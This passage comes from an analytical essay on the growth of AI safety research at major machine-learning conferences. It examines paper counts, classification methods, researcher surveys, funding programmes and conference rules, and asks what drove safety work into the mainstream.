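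Five cases cannot show how often mainstream researchers use safety research. Four were chosen because they are well known and the fifth because it makes a clear contrast, so a success rate of four in five would only reflect that selection. Hundreds of other papers may have had no readers outside the field. A fair estimate would need a list of papers drawn up before anyone knew which ones would be used. Riedel and Deibel's 2020 catalogue of about 360 papers could serve as that list. Someone would have to check how many of those papers have since been used by researchers outside safety, and correct for the popular work that the catalogue's rules excluded.

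## How much of mainstream research is now about safety, and why?

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) sorted 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They found that the share about safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent, or 1,282 papers, in 2025.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
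| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the increase. They nearly tripled in size over this period, but if safety had kept its 2020 share, it would have had about 99 papers in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, roughly one in eight of the additional papers accepted was about safety.

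### What counted as safety

Silva and Oduro asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and they found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities. For this purpose they chose a narrow definition of safety, which they take to be the one leading AI companies use. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. They put papers on discrimination and privacy in a separate ethics class, and papers on the reliability of narrower systems, or on explaining those systems' decisions, in a third.

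Some rules for borderline cases affect the trend. An attack on an image classifier counts as reliability research, but an attack on a language model counts as safety research. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 is therefore counted as moving into safety, even if their motive never changed. The words "highly capable" have a similar effect, because researchers had few such systems to study in 2020. Part of the measured rise is therefore due to the field's move to language models, which would have happened regardless of concern about safety.

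### How far to trust the count

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, screened every title and abstract and flagged 3,172 possible safety papers, including uncertain cases. A second version of the model then assessed how central safety was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped 990 in which safety was only a minor topic.

To check the results, they ran samples through Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics. They agreed on 85 per cent about whether the concern was central, which is weaker than it sounds because most papers passed that test. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

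κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This measure of agreement equals 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it was 0.46, which implies that the models would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance. One author then read every sampled abstract on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. Nobody checked the abstracts on which the models agreed, though both models may have been wrong about some of them.

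These doubts apply more to how fast safety's share grew than to whether it grew. The 990 dropped papers make up 1.4 per cent of the total, and Silva and Oduro report that the gap between the counts before and after the second step stayed about the same every year. Without that step, safety's share would have risen from roughly 2 to 8 per cent, a fourfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. The rise of about six percentage points is the more reliable figure because it is the same either way. The thirteenfold increase starts from only 34 papers, so a few misread abstracts would change it a lot.

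The study also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, so it misses much of what safety organisations produce, including many of their tests. But it is a reasonable measure of how much safety work gets into the main conference tracks.

### Which conferences published it

Four of the ten conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) cover machine learning in general, three (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) cover language processing, and three (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) specialise in ethics and society. NeurIPS supplied 19,441 of the papers.

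| Conferences, 2020–2025 | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven on machine learning and language | 67,582 | 2,119 (3.1%) | about 2,780 (4.1%) |
| Three on ethics and society | 1,708 | 63 (3.7%) | about 1,445 (85%) |

Safety had overtaken ethics at the seven mainstream conferences by 2025, when they accepted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Safety papers make up about the same share of papers at mainstream and ethics conferences, since the mainstream ones publish 97 per cent of safety papers and 97.5 per cent of all papers. Silva and Oduro stress the first figure and conclude that safety research barely enters the ethics conferences, but those conferences publish few papers of any kind. The figures also show that safety researchers have not withdrawn to their own specialist meetings, at least for the work they submit to conferences.

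### Wider definitions

Under a wider definition, safety research looks older and its growth less sudden. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (*AI safety*, 2020) counted interpretability, fairness and privacy as parts of safety and found strong growth from 2015 to 2019. Interpretability and explanation contributed most, while reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can stop an agent) attracted little work.

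In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers found by searching for AI research on safety, robustness or alignment. They ended the search in November 2023 and included only papers that gave the need for safe AI as part of their motivation. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers about superintelligent machines. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends ordinary safety engineering, and worry that tying it to human extinction will put off researchers who doubt that risk. On their definition, many mainstream researchers were doing safety work before chatbots became popular, without safety organisations needing to persuade them. Silva and Oduro would class most of the work on noise and outliers as reliability research.

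Safety's share of research depends on which papers are in the total as well as on how safety is defined, so a broader definition does not always give a larger share. ETO's *AI safety*, a set of national statistics, uses a very broad definition and covers far more than the leading conferences. It lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with Chinese authors. These are 4.5 per cent of the American AI articles and 1.5 per cent of the Chinese AI articles that ETO counts. The same statistics imply a worldwide share of about 3 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent that ETO estimated for 2017–2022.

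The wider categories also grew more slowly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 papers on "responsible AI", which includes fairness and privacy, at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29 per cent. Over the same year, Silva and Oduro's narrower count of safety papers more than tripled.

Two studies can even report similar shares of safety research while counting different papers. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 2,874 purely safety papers among 102,329 from twelve conferences, or 2.8 per cent. Silva and Oduro's figure for all six years is 3.1 per cent. But when Silva and Oduro matched the two collections, they found that their own method had classed only 27 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. It had classed 31 per cent as reliability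 and 32 per cent as unrelated to safety, ethics or reliability. A share of safety research is therefore of little use without the definition behind it.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller mainly wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They built a network of 4,564 authors who had at least two papers on either subject, and linked those who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1 per cent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. If these authors had chosen their co-authors at random, about half of the links would have done so.

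This figure compares safety with ethics, not with the rest of machine learning. Roytburg and Miller excluded papers on other subjects before they drew the network, so a safety researcher's joint papers on translation or computer vision are not counted. Their result is therefore not evidence that safety researchers keep apart from the mainstream. Testing that would require repeating the calculation with a third group, made up of authors who have never written about safety or ethics.

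Even the divide between safety and ethics is less sharp than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests. Half of the authors in the network counted as mixed because they had used terms from both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of pairs of authors who were linked by a chain of at most five joint papers. It was 23.6 per cent for two safety researchers, 16.9 per cent for one researcher from each side, and 15.0 per cent for two ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

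### Leech's estimate

Gavin Leech, the doctoral student who wrote the 2020 forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, also used it to estimate the size of that contribution. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000, and took the fraction of their work that helps with safety, intentionally or not, to be

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

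C is the share of academics' work that goes into capabilities, and CS is the part of that work that also helps make present systems safe. S is the share that goes directly into the safety of present systems. SL is the part of work on present systems' safety that will also help with far more advanced systems. Leech then assumed that academics' work was 80 per cent less effective than work aimed at advanced AI from the start.

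Suppose, using invented values, that there are 90,000 academics, C is 80 per cent, S is 5 per cent, and CS and SL are both 10 per cent. The relevant fraction is then 1.3 per cent, equivalent to 1,170 people, which the discount reduces to 234. Leech cited a review of the field that included about 110 AI researchers who had published on safety in 2019, most of them in or close to the effective altruism movement, which funded much of the early work. On these numbers, academics who may never have thought about advanced AI would contribute about twice as much as the dedicated researchers.

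The answer depends almost entirely on how much to discount work done without the right aim. One commenter thought that lacking this aim might reduce a project's usefulness by 10 per cent, but would not have been surprised by 98 per cent. In the example, a 10 per cent discount leaves the equivalent of 1,053 people, and a 98 per cent discount leaves 23. Another commenter, Buck, guessed that dedicated researchers did about 70 per cent of the work by value, which in the example implies a discount of 96 per cent. Leech admitted that the numbers were probably wrong and asked for any better measure of productivity than a headcount.

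Other replies questioned the value of the overlap. One commenter objected that most academic AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so its side benefits may not leave anyone safer. Another, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology departments, reported having to build more models just to catch unfamiliar or badly taken scans. This commenter said that every major company using machine learning had similar problems and a strong commercial reason to fix them.

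Leech had made a related forecast that companies would have more to gain from solving problems like those of advanced AI as AI systems became more capable. Ordinary academic motives, such as prestige and following leading researchers, might then produce more safety work than the dedicated researchers could. Safety's share of conference papers rose steeply a few years later, so Leech was right about the direction, but the rise alone does not show that it happened for the reasons Leech gave.

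### Why the share rose when it did

Safety's share grew by one percentage point between 2020 and 2023, by 2.5 points in 2024 and by 2.4 in 2025. Because of the delay between submission and publication, few projects started after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have been published before late 2023. The large increase in 2024 is therefore what we would expect if chatbots had caused it.

Chatbots had little to do with the earlier growth. If the share had stayed at its 2020 level, 2023 would have had about 53 safety papers instead of 160. Safety organisations may deserve much of the credit for the roughly 107 extra papers, although researchers also had new faults to study in earlier language models such as GPT-3. But those extra papers amount to less than a tenth of the safety papers that appeared in 2025.

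The suddenness of the later rise is weak evidence about its cause, because other AI topics also grow suddenly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which studied five large conferences from 2017 to 2025, found that topics typically advance in abrupt jumps. Other topics also rose alongside safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift since 2020 towards safety and control, systems that combine text with images, and AI agents. All three became more pressing as language models improved.

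The subfields are more informative. The numbers of papers below follow from the percentages that Silva and Oduro give for each year.

| Subfield | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 (56%) | 417 (33%) |
| Attacking, testing or constraining models | 6 (18%) | about 770 (60%) |
| Agent foundations | 6 (18%) | 8 (1%) |
| Other | 3 (9%) | about 90 (7%) |

About three-fifths of the growth came from papers on attacking models, testing them, or training them to behave as intended. Companies that sell chatbots need this work, because users will try to get dangerous instructions out of them and customers expect them to do as they ask. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents in which MIRI specialised, hardly grew at all. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about four other subjects that matter a great deal to safety organisations: controlling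 untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological weapons.

This pattern suggests that researchers responded more to commercial demand than to safety organisations' priorities. It isn't conclusive, because safety organisations publish much of their work on scheming and dangerous capabilities outside the conferences. MIRI also turned from research to communications and policy in 2024, so agent foundations lost its main source of research as well as lacking commercial demand.

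Interpretability is the best evidence for the influence of safety researchers. It grew about 22-fold even though companies have found few uses for it, and safety researchers did a lot to make it fashionable. Silva and Oduro's definition probably exaggerates this, since it counts general studies of how models represent or reason even when the researchers have no particular interest in safety. Across all the safety papers, 37 per cent of abstracts describe no harm and 94 per cent of papers rely on automated metrics, so people can evidently write papers in this category as ordinary machine-learning research.

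Company demand and the influence of safety researchers also overlap. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a forum post based on a hand-built record of 323 events, counted 25 preprints about RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most of their authors presumably wanted better language models. But safety researchers had brought RLHF to companies, so they influenced the work even of newcomers they had no part in attracting.

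The timing of the growth in safety research fits the arrival of chatbots better than it fits new funding. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021, early enough to have paid for students who published in 2024. But the post identifies only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the largest single subject among the safety papers. That figure excludes company salaries and general grants, which probably paid for much more of the interpretability work. Government funding overtook philanthropy only around 2023, which was late for papers published in 2024, and governments were also reacting to chatbots. Grant programmes may still have determined which people were ready to take up the subject when demand grew.

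Public concern is the weakest of the explanations, at least by itself. The public also worries about bias and privacy, so general alarm about AI should have increased ethics research as well. But the share of ethics papers rose only from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent, while safety's share rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent. Recorded incidents of AI causing harm have continued to increase, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those incidents came too late to have started the rise in safety research, though they may help to sustain it.

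National differences also point towards commercial demand. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's broad count of safety articles grew by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States, while AI research as a whole grew by 119 and 35 per cent. Safety's share of AI research therefore roughly doubled in China and rose by about a quarter in the United States, although most of the organisations that campaigned for safety research were American or British. But China started from a low level, which makes fast growth easier, and ETO's definition includes much that those organisations never promoted.

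On this evidence, chatbots and the companies that sell them probably account for most of the growth since 2023. Safety researchers seem to have influenced the topics of the new papers more than the number of them.

### What data would separate influence from coincidence

A direct test would trace citations from mainstream safety papers back to safety organisations. Someone could take a random sample of the 1,282 papers from 2025, set aside those with an author or funder from a safety organisation, and look up where the rest got their methods, tests and research questions. Roytburg and Miller avoided citations because they are a noisy sign of what authors have absorbed, so each citation would have to be read in context to see whether the paper used the cited work or only mentioned it.

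Authors' earlier publications would show how much of the rise is relabelling. If most people who published attacks on chatbots in 2025 were publishing attacks on image classifiers in 2020, they are still studying the same subject with a new target. If many came from unrelated areas, something drew them in, and researchers could survey them to find out what.

Neither test would show what would have happened without the safety organisations. To estimate that, researchers could compare the problems those organisations promoted with problems that companies wanted solved anyway. Companies badly want language models to stop inventing facts, for example, and would want this even if no safety organisation had ever existed. If papers on invented facts multiplied as fast as papers on attacking and constraining chatbots, commercial demand would be enough to explain both. If the safety topics grew faster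 or began growing earlier, the difference would give a rough estimate of what the safety organisations added.

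## Can persuasion, money or conference rules change what researchers work on?

Companies that sell chatbots will pay for research that makes chatbots easier to sell. Researchers need some other reason to work on problems that companies do not yet need to solve. Safety organisations and funders have tried to persuade researchers that these problems matter and have paid for work on them, and conferences have changed their rules. Any of these measures could make a safety paper as rewarding as another paper due within the year. Some could also give researchers more time before they need to produce a paper, which the slowest safety problems require.

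### Most researchers already agree

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In the latest survey, 72 per cent of respondents favoured more or much more AI safety research, according to Portfolio's Hungarian news article about it, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It had emailed 19,874 addresses of people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

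The 10 per cent response rate could bias the result, but only a large bias would reverse it. If 72 per cent of those who replied want more safety research, most of the people invited want it too, unless fewer than 48 per cent of the rest agree. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, describes several precautions against such a bias. AI Impacts left the topic out of the invitations, paid people to take part, sent many reminders and, in 2023, compared the backgrounds of people who answered with those of people who did not. A more serious problem is that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

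*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 70 per cent of respondents in the 2023 round wanted more priority for safety research, but the question made that an easy answer to give. The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its abilities. Its examples included making algorithms easier to interpret, proving software correct, policy research and long-term threats to humanity, and some respondents also saw an example about bias. A researcher who cares only about biased hiring software could therefore answer "more". The question also asked what society should prioritise, so respondents could answer "more" without committing to change their own plans.

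Other questions in the 2023 round were more directly about what researchers would work on. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

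These answers are less contradictory than they look. In the discussion of *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, one commenter cited the mathematician Richard Hamming's maxim that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Researchers who think this way can believe that misaligned AI would be a disaster and still see no reason to spend next year working on it. Another commenter said that ineffective safety work might do harm by lending support to bad policy.

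Researchers can also believe a danger is real without it being their main concern. In the 2024 round, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5 per cent the year before. Yet when another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe their main concern in their own words, only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence, as Portfolio reports. That survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, so the exact figure is doubtful. But the two results are compatible, because researchers can find a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe frightening when they think about it and still easily forget it while preparing a submission.

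Most researchers can also no longer dismiss the subject as centuries away, as some of those Muehlhauser approached before 2014 did. In the 2024 round, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Respondents who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave 2098, and AI Impacts cannot explain the difference. But even 2098 is within the lifetimes of children now at school.

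If a lack of agreement were holding safety research back, we would expect the number of safety papers to have changed with opinion. The table compares the surveys with Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers at leading conferences. The 2016 and 68 per cent figures both come from *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reported a separate survey from 2019 with similar wording.

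| Survey year | Researchers wanting more priority for safety | Safety's share of conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | – |
| 2019 | 68% | 0.5% (in 2020) |
| 2023 | 70% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 72% | 4.0% |

Opinion had shifted by 21 points before safety papers reached 1 per cent of the total. Most of the growth in papers came later, while opinion barely changed. Persuasion may still have helped, since the two surveys before 2020 used different samples and definitions, and a change of mind may take years to affect what a field publishes. But the timing suggests that researchers who already favoured safety work needed something else, such as a problem they could publish on or an employer who wanted it solved.

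### What an hour of conversation can do

AI experts may approve of safety research in general without knowing the particular arguments behind it. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Safety researchers give this as one of their main reasons for expecting harm from a system that nobody designed to be hostile.

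The experts who worried least also knew the least about AI safety ideas. Field concluded that people who want to communicate AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. That may be right, but a single survey can't show whether learning the concepts made people worried or whether people who were already worried looked them up. Testing this would require surveying researchers, explaining the concepts to them, and surveying them again later.

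In early 2022, Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for up to an hour each. Most had published at the previous year's NeurIPS or ICML. At the start, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety in some form and 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Gates presented the main arguments, including instrumental convergence, and asked the researchers whether the arguments seemed valid. Five to six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 per cent said it had led them to do anything new at work.

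Both numbers probably overstate the effect. People who agree to spend an hour discussing the future of AI are likely to be more open to the subject than their colleagues, and they may want to please an interviewer they liked. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else. "Anything new" could also mean something much smaller than a change of research topic. Even so, the same people gave both answers, so the gap between 51 and 15 per cent shows that most of those whose beliefs changed did not change their work.

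Researchers interested in alignment research often told Gates in interviews that they would need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Those who were not interested said they had other priorities and skills, wanted to see the problem in existing systems, or thought that people closer to the most advanced models should deal with it. An interviewer can supply some of the missing knowledge, but overcoming the other obstacles takes a well-posed problem, a grant or a different job.

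Gates and Collin Burns, a machine-learning researcher, later ran a small test of written arguments, described in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. They asked 28 randomly selected authors from three large conferences to read several short introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked and agreed with each. The readers preferred technical texts that machine-learning researchers had written for their colleagues to more philosophical ones. Comments on the write-up mention high scores for a series by Steinhardt and for Gates's own material, and low scores for essays by Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy.

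With 28 readers, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the ranking of individual texts means little. Gates also had an interest in one of the winners. The general preference is easier to believe because it fits another result from the 2023 survey. In that survey, 55 per cent of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. A reader who expects outsiders to be confused will listen more readily to someone who has trained a neural network.

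Persuasion takes little enough time that a low success rate could still be worthwhile. If one in ten of those who did something new had gone on to change topic, a hundred hours of interviews would have brought in one or two researchers. But persuasion doesn't change the job market. In the earlier career example, it can make a researcher willing to give up more papers to work on safety, but it can't reduce the number they have to give up.

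### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

In principle, money can make up for lost papers. The best evidence on how much it takes comes from medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of that field, lets most applicants choose their own topics, but it also requests proposals on subjects it wants studied more, such as a particular disease. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to study how scientists weigh money against changing direction.

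Myers examined several hundred requests from the late 2000s, comparing the subject of each with scientists' earlier publications and checking who applied. The further a scientist's work was from the subject, the more they would have to learn and leave behind. Some requests also offered more money than others. Myers's model allowed for scientists considering their competition, since a popular request gives each applicant a smaller chance of winning.

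A simplified version of the reasoning shows how such data yield a price. Suppose a scientist's inclination to apply is

a × ln(M) − b × d,

where M is the money the scientist can expect, d is the distance from their present work, and a and b measure how much each matters. If d increases by one unit, the inclination stays the same only if M is multiplied by exp(b/a). Whoever can estimate a and b from who applied for what can therefore say how much extra money compensates for a given distance.

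In a 2018 draft, whose abstract is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or about $1 million more a year, which implies a starting point of roughly $330,000. Myers called this a small change in substance, so the scientists were still working on something related to their old subject. The published version's abstract gives no dollar figure, but the paper also concludes that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money and that "the switching costs of science are large".

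Myers also estimated how productive such grants were, and found that the extra cost of choosing the topic may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue this money. The 2018 draft was less favourable, putting the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research at about the same level.

Machine-learning researchers can probably change topic for less money than biologists. A biologist may have to replace animals, equipment and specialised staff, while a machine-learning group can download a new dataset and keep its computers. But an established researcher still gives up a reputation and a stock of half-finished ideas, and a grant has to compete with company salaries. Myers's result suggests that paying senior researchers to change topic is an expensive way to redirect a field, and this conclusion is more likely to apply to machine learning than the exact amount is.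 At $1 million each, an extra hundred researchers would cost $100 million a year, more than Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in 2021, its highest year.

Beginners have much less to give up than established scientists. If a doctoral student costs a funder $100,000 a year, the money needed to get one established scientist to change topic slightly would pay for ten students who have not yet chosen a subject. But most of these students would need supervisors, and a supervisor who knows nothing about safety is likely to steer them towards familiar work.

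Researchers who already work close to a funder's chosen topic find it easiest to apply for a grant, and some would have done the same research without one. If a funder makes 100 grants of $300,000 and 70 go to people who were going to do the work anyway, it has spent $1 million for each of the 30 researchers whose direction it changed. Researchers can also describe their existing work in the funder's vocabulary, which takes little effort because safety is defined so loosely.

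### Buying time instead

A funder can also pay for a scientist's time and leave the topic to the scientist. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private foundation, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. If it drops them, it keeps funding them for a while as they find other support. The NIH's ordinary grants pay for a specified project, come up for renewal sooner, and are hard to renew after a failure.

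The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995, and tracked their work until 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). Because the appointees were already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues compared them with other scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on NIH grants. They gave extra weight to those who most resembled the appointees at the outset. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

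The appointees published about 39 per cent more papers than the comparison would predict, and roughly twice as many that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also produced about a third more flops, or papers cited less than their least successful earlier work. If the institute had merely picked people who were about to do well, they should have had more successes but not more failures. Taking bigger risks increases both. Their subjects also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new questions.

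The appointees also received generous funding, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effect of the money from that of the institute's patience. The institute did not choose the scientists at random either, and it may have seen promise that was not visible in their publication records. The study is still good evidence that able scientists take on riskier work when they will not lose their funding after an early failure.

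The life-science example applies only partly to machine learning. Long, tolerant support would let a professor start a safety project that might take four years to produce anything, but the professor's students would still have to find jobs when their own contracts end. A patient funder would have to protect the students too, for example by paying them through a year in which they have nothing to publish. The life scientists also followed their curiosity, and a machine-learning researcher given five years of the same freedom might work on a new way to make models more capable instead of on safety.

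In the two studies, NIH requests choose the topic but keep scientists on an ordinary grant schedule, while Howard Hughes gives scientists a longer schedule and does not choose the topic. A funder who wants slow research on safety has to pay for both the change of topic and the extra time. It can reduce the cost by selecting people who already want to do this work and lack only the time, since it doesn't have to compensate them for changing direction.

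### Who is paying for safety research

Coefficient Giving, the foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the largest private funder of technical safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first submitted a statement of at most 300 words, so a busy professor could find out with an afternoon's work whether the foundation was interested. At Myers's price, $40 million would shift the work of 40 established scientists by one standard deviation for a year. In practice, much of the money in such a programme goes to people whose work is already close to the subject.

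The British government's AI Security Institute began a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It started with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, and offered up to £1 million per project, along with computing. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the backers, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The institute deliberately included fields beyond machine learning. Its list of research questions has some for specialists in computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science, written in terms they already use, which is close to the plain description that Amodei wanted in 2013.

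Government science agencies have also funded safety research. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, the main American funder of academic computer science, awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects on the safety of systems that learn, through a programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Such an award also raises a professor's standing at their university, which a grant from an unfamiliar foundation may not do. It typically lasts about three years, which is much longer than a conference cycle but normal for an academic grant, so it makes safety competitive with other subjects without giving it more time than they get.

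Most of these projects are too recent to show what they will produce. Counting their papers, once they appear, will not show how many researchers the money drew into safety research. A funder could find out by tracking applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar at the start, so if the winners later did far more safety research, the grants would probably be the reason. If the unsuccessful applicants did the same work with other money, the funder was mostly paying for research that would have happened anyway.

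The same test could be applied to the training programme MATS, which reports that about four in five of its alumni still work on AI safety. But people who apply usually want a career in safety already, and the organisers choose the most promising of them, so some would have entered the field without help. The programme's clearest contribution is to give fellows what Gates's interviewees lacked: a mentor, a stipend, computing power and often a research question.

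MATS also shows that a programme can bring people into safety research without giving them time for long projects. Its main phase lasts about three months, and although many fellows stay on for another six to twelve months, a beginner who wants an extension needs a result quickly. Projects like the follow-ups to emergent misalignment fit that schedule very well, but even an important project doesn't fit if it needs two years of failed attempts.

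### What conferences can require

Conferences can reach every author at once at very little cost. In 2020 NeurIPS required each paper to include a "broader impact" statement covering ethical questions and likely consequences for society, including harmful ones. Authors who saw no such consequences could write that the section did not apply. A year later the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors report, among many other things, whether they have discussed negative effects.

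Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos (2021) analysed a sample of 300 statements. Common topics were bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, and the statements varied widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all of that year's papers and found similarly large differences in how much authors wrote and how willing they were to mention harms alongside benefits. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance.

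Authors also wrote the statement after finishing the research, often in the last days before the deadline, when it could change a paper's wording but hardly its subject. They had little to gain from being very frank, and a frank statement might have given a reviewer something to object to. The rule may have led some authors to think about consequences before their next project, but that can't be learned from reading the statements. A better test would be to compare the later work of authors who faced the rule in 2020 with that of people who published at a conference without it.

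A conference has more influence over what people study when it offers them somewhere to publish. The AAAI conference in January 2026 had a special track for papers on AI alignment, with its own reviewers. AAAI had run tracks on safe and robust AI in 2023 and 2024, but the 2026 title refers much more directly to the safety organisations' concern. A track like this shows students that the subject is respectable and reduces the risk that a reviewer will reject a paper because its topic is strange. It also lets authors list a well-known conference on their CVs.

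The track followed the same schedule as the rest of the conference, so it gave authors no extra time. It can improve a paper's chance of acceptance, but in the career example a better chance was worth much less than a shorter project. Some of its papers would presumably have gone to the main track anyway. Judging whether the track changed what researchers work on requires counting the authors who published their first alignment paper there and then wrote a second, which will take a few years.

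Researchers can also try to influence the field through position papers, which argue for a view about it and need not report a new method or experiment. ICML opened a track for them in 2024 and NeurIPS followed in 2025. These tracks are useful for problems that still lack a test, because an author can get credit for explaining the problem and how people might measure progress on it. Steinhardt had recommended that MIRI write this kind of explanation in 2014. A position paper can also take weeks instead of months, which suits someone with a short time horizon. But arguing that a problem deserves ten years of work does not fund that work, and a student with only position papers would struggle to get a technical job.

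To encourage longer projects, a conference rule would have to make extra papers less valuable. ICLR's limit of 20 submissions per author is too high to affect almost anyone. If a conference allowed only two, an author who had already written two would gain nothing there by rushing out a third, and might spend the time on a slower project. But authors could submit the third paper to a rival conference, so the large conferences would have to act together. Employers would have to change too, perhaps by reading only a candidate's three best papers. These changes would help safety no more than other slow subjects, but more than subjects where a good result takes six months.

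Journals that accept papers year-round remove the deadline without limiting anyone's output. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which began in 2022, asks reviewers whether a paper's claims are sound and whether some readers would find them interesting, rather than how novel or important they are. That helps researchers whose careful work on an unfashionable problem keeps having bad luck in conference review, but it does little for those who have no result yet.

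Doctoral fellowships come closest to giving researchers both a choice of subject and more time. Open Philanthropy began one for AI researchers in 2018, with support for up to five years. Such a fellowship reaches students before they have much to lose by specialising in safety, and they don't have to depend on a supervisor's grant for some other subject. A student with secure funding can begin an 18-month project in the second year and recover if it fails. But the fellowship ends with the doctorate, and hiring committees will then compare the student with applicants who spent the same years on shorter projects.

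## What is lost when safety work is fitted to the field's tastes?

Safety research spreads most easily when it helps companies build products, can be scored, and yields a paper within months. Work chosen for those qualities may do less to prevent harm. A method that helps build products can also speed up the development of dangerous systems, a score can improve without the danger falling, and researchers who need papers can neglect the hardest questions. Safety researchers can avoid these problems by working apart from the mainstream, but then fewer outsiders check their work.

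### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

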